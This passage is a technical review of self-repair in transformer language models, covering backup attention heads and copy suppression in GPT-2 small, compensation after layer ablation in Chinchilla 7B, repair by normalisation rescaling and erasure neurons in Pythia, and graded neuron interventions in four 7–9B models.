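If compensation takes time, an experimenter can measure the direct effect by removing a component quickly and recording the result before the rest of the system adjusts. Measuring again later with the component still missing gives the total effect, and the difference between the two is the compensation. The zebrafish experiment does not quite follow this plan, because the knockout and the knockdown differed in their effects on the messenger RNA as well as in how long they lasted.

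It is better to compare deletions of the same gene at different times. RB1 is a protein that keeps cells from dividing. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that when researchers deleted its gene in resting mouse cells, the cells could start dividing again. Resting cells from mice that had lacked the gene since conception could not, at least partly because the level of a related protein, p107, had increased to compensate. Both sets of cells lacked the gene, but only the second had all of development to adjust to its absence.

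Deleting a gene, the slower intervention, sometimes has a larger effect than rapidly destroying its protein. Si, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Non-redundant roles for paralogous proteins in the yeast glucose-sensing pathway*, deleted genes that help yeast sense sugar, and separately tagged their proteins so that the cell would destroy them when exposed to a plant hormone. Deleting the genes for four of the proteins, Gpb1, Gpb2, Tpk3 and Rgt2, changed the cells' response to glucose, but destroying the proteins made no measurable difference over four hours. The fast method may have left enough protein for the cells to respond normally. Alternatively, the deleted strains may have changed in other ways over many generations, so that part of the effect came from those later changes and not from the protein's immediate role. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would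 have to measure how much protein remained and follow the cells for longer.

Ablating a head while a language model runs is a fast intervention because the model's weights do not change. Any self-repair in that run must come from parts that formed during training, including backup heads that take over when others are ablated. Training the model further without the head would be a slow intervention, and it could produce compensation that the original model did not have.

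## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case of self-repair in a language model came from the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification, because the missing name, Mary, is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

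Wang and colleagues found a circuit, a set of components that together perform most of the task, made up of 26 heads. The circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the three name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead, meaning they take information from that position, and they raise the score of the name they find there. Two more heads, in layers 10 and 11, also attend to "Mary" but lower her score. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers and guess that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

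To check that they had not missed any name movers, the group ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences about three unrelated people. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. The group then looked for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the lead and called the top eight "backup name movers", an arbitrary cut-off. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

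Two of the eight backup heads are in layer 9. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so these two give exactly the same output whether or not the name movers are ablated. If they matter more after the ablation, later parts of the model must be processing their output differently.

### Where the lead comes from after the ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation on their own sentences, setting the three outputs to zero. They also measured the heads' direct contributions to the lead, in logits:

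| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead of the right name in the output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the lead because other parts of the model also contribute. The direct effect of removing the name movers is −2.52 logits and the total effect is −0.28, so self-repair makes up 2.24 logits, or 89% of the loss. The eight backups gained 1.11 and the remaining heads gained 1.16, so about half of the heads' response came from outside the group Wang and colleagues named. Some of these gains may come from the final rescaling, which, according to Rushing and Nanda, may account for 30% of self-repair on ordinary text.

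Removing the eight backups from the intact model lowers the lead by 0.30 logits. Removing them along with the name movers lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects (0.67). Removing the name movers alone lowers it by 0.28, so once they are gone, removing the backups lowers it by a further 1.02. About half of the original lead remains with all eleven heads removed, so the list of backups is probably incomplete.

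### Copy suppression

The negative heads account for much of the response outside the eight backups. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the one in layer 10, L10H7, on ordinary text as well as on this task. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" because the word has already occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which raises the probability of "war". The head does this only when earlier parts of the model confidently predict a word that already appears in the text.

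The head's weights fit this description. When the group fed it the vector for a predicted word, it attended most to that same word for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85%, the word it attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. The group then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's probabilities remained. Only 45% remained when measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error, partly because the head changes the scores of many unlikely words that copy suppression does not cover.

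If an experimenter removes the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" by less. This counts as self-repair. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the ablation and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in contribution. They attribute nearly all of that 39% to copy suppression. When they replaced the signal from the name movers with one from an unrelated sentence, the negative heads attended about equally to "Mary" and "John".

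Self-repair also occurs between the two negative heads. When L10H7 suppresses a word, it leaves less for the head in layer 11 to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes the later head suppress more. The pair resembles a chain of just two layers, each correcting part of a shared error.

Unlike copy suppression heads, backup heads raise the score of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the name movers have already copied it. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy her name. Both mechanisms are cases of feedforward cancellation because the effects have the same signs. Here, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" directly and lower it indirectly by reducing the backup heads' attention to her name.

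McDougall and colleagues could not identify the signal that holds the backup heads back. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, so another part of the output must carry the signal. The signal could indicate that the task is already done, as the iterative inference hypothesis would predict, but the experiments do not show this.

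It is also unclear why such heads form. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so might favor networks with backup components. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Pythia-410M also compensated for the loss of its name-retrieving heads on this same task, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair in general.

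### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at which heads pushed the right answer after the ablation. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that would work without knowing the right answer. The experimenter has to supply the primary heads, here the three name movers, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all possible next tokens.
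2. Ablate one other head, record how the logits change, and restore it. Repeat this for each of the 141 remaining heads.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn and record the further change.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

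The size of a change is

E = Σ pᵢ·(vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting the average removes any shift that affects all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the probabilities as they were.

The subtraction in step 5 separates backups from heads that matter all the time. A head whose effect has size 4 in both conditions scores zero, while one whose effect grows from 0.04 to 0.36 scores 0.32. Step 4 alone would rank the first head higher because its effect is much larger.

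### Why a dormant backup can be invisible

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by examining heads one at a time in the intact model. Their proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and let b be the activity of a backup, normally 1. The answer's score is

score = q + (1 − q)·b

With the primary heads present, q is 1 and the score is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup or adjusting it slightly changes nothing, because the factor in front of b is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that is equally active but doesn't appear in the formula. Any measure based only on activity, ablation effect and sensitivity to small adjustments must therefore rank the two heads equally. Once the primary heads are removed, the score equals b. Ablating the backup then lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant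 head still changes nothing.

The backup in this example never changes its own activity, like the yeast proteins that were already abundant enough to cover for a lost duplicate.

The proof does not cover comparisons between heads. Across sentences, the real backups tend to produce large outputs when the name movers do, and ranking heads by this co-activation in the intact model finds the backups almost as well as the new method does. The real backups are also not fully dormant, since they contribute 0.57 logits to the intact model's lead.

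The backup heads do not seem to switch on suddenly, either. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, from full strength to zero. The size of the backups' output, relative to its normal value, rose from 1.00 to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15. This rise is very nearly linear, whereas a backup that switched on only when the name movers failed would produce a bend. These figures are averages over eight heads and could hide bends in some of them, but the result fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that most of the later heads in this circuit already oppose the name movers' signal before any ablation.

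### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
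| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 |
| Growth in the effect of ablation (the new method) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the right name's lead | 0.971 |

The last score does better than the new method, but calculating it requires knowing the right answer. It is also close to the measurement Wang and colleagues used to choose the eight backups, which gives it an advantage when tested against their list. To reduce this problem, Gong and colleagues made another list without removing anything from the model, choosing five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The new method scored 0.983 on this list, although three of the five heads were also on the original list.

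Only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, so the ROC-AUC can be high even when a few dozen other heads rank above some of them. The method's top eight heads included four of the known backups, and its top twenty included about six. The other heads near the top may be false positives or undocumented backups.

The group tested whether any serious damage would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the shift in output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does.

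### Blocking the response

A head can become more important after an ablation without contributing to the repair. To test for repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely between samples.

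The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice the drop caused by freezing them. Other heads probably compensated for part of the freezing, as they do after an ablation.

Freezing heads that are not known backups can also have a large effect. Freezing the top eight heads by co-activation lost 1.97 logits, although only three of them were known backups. Freezing the top eight by the best gradient-based score lost 1.36, and none of those were known backups. This can happen when a frozen negative head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the name movers are removed. A large effect therefore shows that a group's response matters, but not that the group consists of backups.

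### Completing the circuit

An explanation of a circuit should also predict what happens when part of the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the full model and from their circuit, which ran without the model's other heads. The two responded alike for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which their leads differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the intact model's lead.

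Gong and colleagues applied this test to the removal of the name movers. They define incompleteness as the difference between the resulting drop in the full model and the drop in the circuit. It was 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backups and 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit without backups gave 0.24, and adding random heads gave 0.50. Heads chosen only for their effect after the name movers' removal gave the lowest value, 0.18, even though that ranking is poor at finding the known backups, so a circuit can evidently show the right overall drop while containing the wrong heads.

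The group therefore also compared the lead after removing the name movers and the method's eight heads with the lead after removing the name movers and the known backups. The two differed by 0.99 logits on average. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, but the difference was 1.24 with random heads in place of the method's eight, and removing the name movers and known backups lowers the lead by only 1.30.

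### Other models

Nobody has a list of known backups for any model other than GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models read a random sequence of tokens twice. They can predict the second copy using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The group removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten others chosen by the method. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads.

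The method's choices did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B. But the gradient-based score, which had done much worse on GPT-2 small, did slightly better than the method here, with an average ratio across families of 6.9 against 6.7. Choosing the next-strongest induction heads also did more damage than the method in three of the eight models. So for induction, the intact model already provides most of the information needed to choose damaging heads.

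Gong and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 small to see whether a head's growth predicts how much it contributes to the repair, which they measured by freezing heads one at a time. They tested four groups of primary heads, each with three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so growth is a weak predictor of a head's share of the repair.

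## Layer and head ablation in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia

The experiments on GPT-2 small used one kind of sentence, but two studies soon showed that self-repair also occurs in other models and on other text. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers of a much larger model while it recalled facts, and Rushing and Nanda disabled single heads in several models on ordinary text. Most later work measures self-repair in the same ways, though it has changed how researchers interpret some of the results.

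### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

The larger model came from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and had 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual statements with the answer missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with the output it produced on a different prompt. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. The result depended heavily on the replacement prompt, so they averaged over 15 of them.

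They recorded every layer's direct effect in both the intact and the damaged run. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 began to raise the answer's logit substantially more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. To measure the whole response, they added up these differences:

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

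The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in contribution to the answer's logit across all attention and MLP layers downstream of the ablated one. In an invented example, the ablated layer contributed 2 logits. After ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and the late MLP layers' combined contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.7. The compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the answer's logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

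They then plotted the compensatory effect against the ablated layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a line for each layer. The fit was poor for early layers, which have almost no direct effect but supply information that later layers need, and for the last layers, which have little downstream of them. It was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. If every prompt recovered exactly half of its loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

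The slope of the line shows how much the model recovers. It was below one for every layer after the thirteenth, so the repair was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. (The thermostat formula would turn this into an apparent loop gain of about 2.3, although a forward pass contains no loop.)

### Takeover and eased suppression

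The 70% combines two kinds of response. In one, a later attention layer contributes more to the answer after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, though they admit the name is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance. In the other, late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit, which they call erasure, lower it less once the attention layer that promoted the token is ablated.

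The regression cannot distinguish erasure from a backup. When an experimenter ablates a layer that contributes u logits, a later layer that was cancelling them goes from −u to 0, and a dormant backup goes from 0 to u. The compensatory effect is u in both cases, so the points lie on the same line. The two differ in the later layer's contribution before the ablation, which is negative for erasure and zero or positive for a backup.

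McGrath and colleagues therefore plotted attention and MLP layers separately. When they ablated earlier layers, changes in attention contributed more to the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was a much better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure thus mainly reflects a weakening of suppression that was already present in the intact model, and has little to do with attention heads taking over a lost function.

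If Ahmad and colleagues are right that the opposition exists before any ablation, takeover and eased suppression have the same cause. The Chinchilla experiment also did not establish whether the attention in layer 20 restores only the answer's logit or also supplies other information that later layers would have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that finding out would require ablating several layers at once.

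### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the text that its developers had trained it on. They followed the logit of the token that actually came next, which is not always the one the model ranks first. In symbols, their measure of total effect minus direct effect is

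self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which rarely favours the right token, so ΔDE is close to the original direct effect with its sign reversed. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the measure works out as follows:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened downstream |
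|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair (their own example) |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components worked less well |

Rushing and Nanda found partial repair for many heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, especially heads in later layers. A given head contributes little on most tokens, so they often averaged over only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

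Repair varied widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were clearly repaired on average, but the repair ranged across tokens from almost nothing to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Another head often had a large direct effect, but this showed no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the scatter in the Chinchilla results came from removing entire layers, but it persisted when they removed single heads. They concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, could be right, and that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

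### Repair by rescaling

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B underwent repair. The attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation, which rescales the activations before the logits, can respond when a head in the last layer is ablated.

Let S be the factor by which the normalisation divides the stream in the intact run, and S′ the factor after the ablation. Before the division, the stream's contribution to the right token is S·logit. The ablation changes it by S·ΔDE, because direct effects use the original factor. Dividing by S′ gives the new logit:

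new logit = (S/S′)·(logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit leaves

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

The first term is the repair. S is proportional to the length of the stream vector, and the output of a head that promotes the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing the head therefore makes S′ smaller than S.

A small change in length is enough, because the first term depends on the whole logit, not just the head's share of it. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.03. The logit then changes by 0.03 × 10 − 1.03 × 0.5, or about −0.2, so rescaling alone gives the partial repair in the table, without any response from another component. If the head had contributed only 0.2, the logit would have risen by about 0.1. Rescaling can therefore produce overcorrection, and it probably explains some of the scatter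 between tokens, since the logit need not scale with the head's contribution.

The rescaling also widens the gaps between the tokens' logits. A ratio of 1.02 turns a gap of 10 into one of 10.2, which makes the model slightly more confident.

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much rescaling contributes to self-repair by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total. On the tokens where a head mattered most, the remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers, which they treat as a rough indication. Because some tokens gave extreme ratios, they clipped each value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling offsets about 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. Choosing the tokens with the largest direct effects also tends to raise the estimate, because other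 components probably promote the same answer on those tokens, which makes the head better aligned with the residual stream.

Two later studies tested whether rescaling could explain the apparent responses of other components. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for GPT-2 small's backup heads with every normalisation step's scale factors frozen at their values from the intact model. The known backups kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, while average growth in the other heads' effects fell from about zero to below zero. This made the backups easier to distinguish from the other heads, and the ranking's ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

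Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the components they checked. Some of these components opposed the model's answer before the intervention and supported it afterwards, and rescaling by a positive number cannot reverse a sign. Instead of deleting anything, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a statement of the opposite truth value. This need not shorten the residual stream, so their low figure does not contradict the estimate of 30%. They still recommend freezing the scale factor in any experiment that deletes a component.

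### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the neurons in the MLP layers responsible for the reduced suppression. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, chose the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and picked out the neuron that repaired most on each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total contribution would have missed the suppression.

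These erasure neurons are the MLP's counterpart to the copy-suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A few of them can account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the layer, compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

Picking the strongest neuron separately for each token makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. About 40% of the neurons in these final layers changed their contributions slightly, in both directions, and many of these changes cancelled out. The gains of the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically suppressing the right token before the ablation, so the lower-ranked neurons must have contributed to the repair in some way other than suppressing that token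 less.

The neurons that contributed most to the repair also varied with the text. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This is evidence against a fixed group of neurons that repairs that head across texts in general. It fits better with many neurons that each suppress particular words, and suppress them less when the head promoting those words is ablated.

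### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The amount of repair also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but later layers may never have received a zero vector from that component during training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

Mean and resample ablation can give different answers even when averaged over many texts. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares its input. The later component outputs 0 under mean ablation but always outputs 1 under resample ablation. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled choice because every replacement is an output that the component actually produces. The experimenter can also choose donor texts that share the features the ablation should leave alone.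 However, resampling adds noise, and a single donor may restore part of the signal that the experiment was meant to remove.

Two experiments compared the three methods. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and counted how often the scale factor fell on the tokens where the head mattered most. Gong and colleagues ranked the backup heads in GPT-2 small again with each method.

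| Replacement | Tokens on which the scale factor fell | ROC-AUC for finding backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0.941 |
| Mean | 98.75% | 0.974 |
| Resample | 90.66% | 0.961 |

Zero-ablating a different head in the same layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit. Only rescaling can explain this effect. Some heads in GPT-2 small showed no such difference between ablation methods. Experiments that use zero ablation may therefore measure more repair by rescaling, but the choice of method had little effect on which heads looked like backups.

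Any replacement also disturbs the stream, and later layers might respond to the size of the disturbance rather than to the missing content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image-recognition model with control disturbances that matched the ablation in size and location but were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on the content, not the size. The model combines transformer layers with another design, so the result may not carry over to language models, but the same control would be easy to apply to them.

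### Why self-repair arises

Self-repair protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues remark that self-repair therefore looks like a waste of parameters, and ask what benefit it could have during training.

Dropout was the first suggested explanation for self-repair, and OpenAI did train GPT-2 with it, at a rate of 0.1. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though Google DeepMind trained it without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers. Like the Pythia results, this shows that self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the hypothesis, but dropout could still increase self-repair.

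Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) provide indirect evidence that it might in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model, with and without dropout, and then tried to change facts the models had stored. One editing method succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well in both. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. They did not ablate any components, but they also trained two sizes of Pythia at different dropout rates. Ablating the heads of those models would test the hypothesis directly.

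Dropout may also affect the two kinds of repair differently. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and tentatively attribute this to the dropout in both designs. If they are right, dropout could encourage spare copies while making layers less likely to cancel what an earlier layer wrote. Two model families are too few to establish this, since they differ from the others in many ways.

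McGrath and colleagues conjectured a different cause, which they call natural dropout. If training occasionally breaks a component, a network with backups would lose less each time. Later studies of Pythia's training show that functions move between components. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. Some heads gradually lost functions they had performed earlier, while the models' performance held up and their overall method stayed the same.

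*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) shows that the heads most important for grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject, can change during training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for nearly all of this behavior early in training, but by step 18,000 of 143,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. No model examined had the same top three heads near the start of training and at the end.

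This turnover is limited evidence for natural dropout. The conjecture requires components to fail while a backup is available, but a head may also stop performing a function because another head has learned to perform it better. In Pythia-1B, the function moved from layer 15 to layer 13. Self-repair within a forward pass cannot move a function to an earlier layer, because layer 13 has finished before layer 15 begins. Testing the conjecture would require finding sudden failures during training and checking whether self-repair limited the damage or grew afterwards.

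The third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the first head capable of a task does it and cancels the signal that the task needs doing. As further evidence, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream from before the name movers had acted, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text without ablation, so they evidently do not exist only as spares. However, some heads, such as those that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, seem to have one specialised role in a circuit, and the hypothesis describes them poorly.

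Much of self-repair may need none of these explanations. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Suppression can be useful in the intact model, as copy suppression is, so training can reward it. It will still weaken when an experimenter removes the component that was promoting the suppressed word. Rushing and Nanda write that they at first assumed models repaired themselves intentionally, and that discovering rescaling made them doubt it.

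Takeover by later attention heads is harder to explain as a by-product. Of the three proposals about it, iterative inference is the most specific because it predicts which heads should take over and what should trigger them. But McDougall and colleagues could not identify what triggers the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

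## Graded interventions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

Ahmad and colleagues measured self-repair by applying signals of several sizes, as an engineer does to measure a circuit's gain. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They gradually changed the signal in one or two neurons from its normal value to its opposite and beyond, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

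### Paired statements and a dose scale

The models classified factual statements as true or false. The group took about 1,200 known facts and made a false partner for each by replacing the last part with another of the same kind, such as "football" for "baseball". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on for a true statement) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

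In each model, one or two neurons that respond differently to true and false statements strongly influence the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. When they gave the core the activation it has on the partner statement, the margin fell by 53 to 57%, which they describe as the core's share of the effect. But this swap reverses the core's signal, so if the core alone determined the verdict, the margin would become its negative, a fall of 200%. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the signal, removing the signal without reversing it would lower the margin by only about 27%.

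The dose λ places any value v of a core neuron on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of +1, setting it to 3 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 its signal is reversed. The group also tested −3, −5 and −7, which push the neuron beyond its activation on either statement.

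### Measuring one unit inside the altered model

The next step is to find out what a later part of the model contributes while the core is at a given dose. Ahmad and colleagues did this for single units, meaning a neuron or one direction in the output of an attention head or MLP layer:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same distance from the midpoint, on the opposite side. Record the later unit's activation.
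3. Run the original statement again with the core at dose λ, but give the later unit the activation from step 2. Record the new margin.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first one.

The result, E(λ), is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if the unit opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs of the original statement, so its own effect cancels. Everything after the unit can respond, so E(λ) is the unit's total effect in the altered model.

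In Gemma, for example, one neuron in layer 38 promotes the word "wrong". With the core reversed, the margin on true statements was 1.55, and it fell to 1.08 when the group replaced this neuron's activation. The neuron was therefore contributing 0.47 logits to the right answer, compared with −1.42 in the intact model.

### Counterweights and relays

For doses between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues describe each unit with a straight line, which they call an affine law:

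E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how the unit's contribution changes with the core's signal, and "own" is what the unit contributes without that signal. True and false statements have separate values of "own" but share one γ. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises when the core's signal is weakened. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

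The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a neuron in layer 27 that acts on the logit of "false". For true statements, its "own" is −1.78 and its γ is −1.16:

| Dose | Measured, true statements | Measured, false statements | Line for true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.86 | −2.88 | −2.94 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.62 |
| −3 | 2.93 | 3.22 | 1.71 |
| −5 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.03 |
| −7 | 4.08 | 4.65 | 6.35 |

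In the intact model the neuron opposes the right answer by almost 3 logits, and about 39% of that opposition comes from the core. Removing the core's signal reduces the neuron's opposition by that amount, and an ablation study would count the reduction as self-repair. Beyond −1 the response no longer follows the line. It first becomes steeper and then levels off, with almost no change from −5 to −7. Only 10 of the 68 units with a reliable slope stayed on their lines past full reversal.

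We can convert γ into the g of the feedforward formula, y = (1 + g)·x, in which a later part cancels some of an earlier part's effect. E(λ) compares two statements whose cores both move, so when only one statement's core goes from +1 to −1, the linear model predicts a response from the neuron of 1.16 logits, not 2.32. Reversing Qwen's core lowered the margin by an average of 5.15 logits, so without this response it would have fallen by about 6.3. The neuron alone therefore offsets about 18% of the loss, which gives a g of about −0.18. The same calculation for the strongest counterweight tested in each of the other models gives −0.22 in Gemma, −0.11 in Mistral and −0.015 in Llama.

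The group tested 81 units that the core could influence. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. All 18 of these units in Llama were counterweights, whereas Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

A counterweight can support the right answer. One direction in a Mistral attention head supports the right answer by about 0.22 logits in the intact model and by about 0.30 without the core's signal. The core reduces this direction's support, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small suppress the backup heads.

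The model's weights partly predict how strongly a unit will respond. The group measured how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions each unit reads from it. The rank correlation between this match and the size of γ was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. The match does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about equally well with the unit's whole contribution in the intact model (own + γ), so the result does not show that the weights predict γ separately from own.

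The counterweights were present before instruction training. In the base version of Qwen, the layer 27 neuron moved from −4.91 to +7.15 over the full range of doses, with true and false statements combined. In the instruction-trained version, it moved from −5.76 to +8.74 on the same statements.

### How straight the lines are

A reliable slope does not show that a response is straight. A backup that stayed inactive until the damage passed some level, and then switched on, would also have one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, and only afterwards measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91% of the variance in these new measurements in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. (The Mistral result depends on the separate values of "own". With a single value, the lines did worse than each unit's average would have.)

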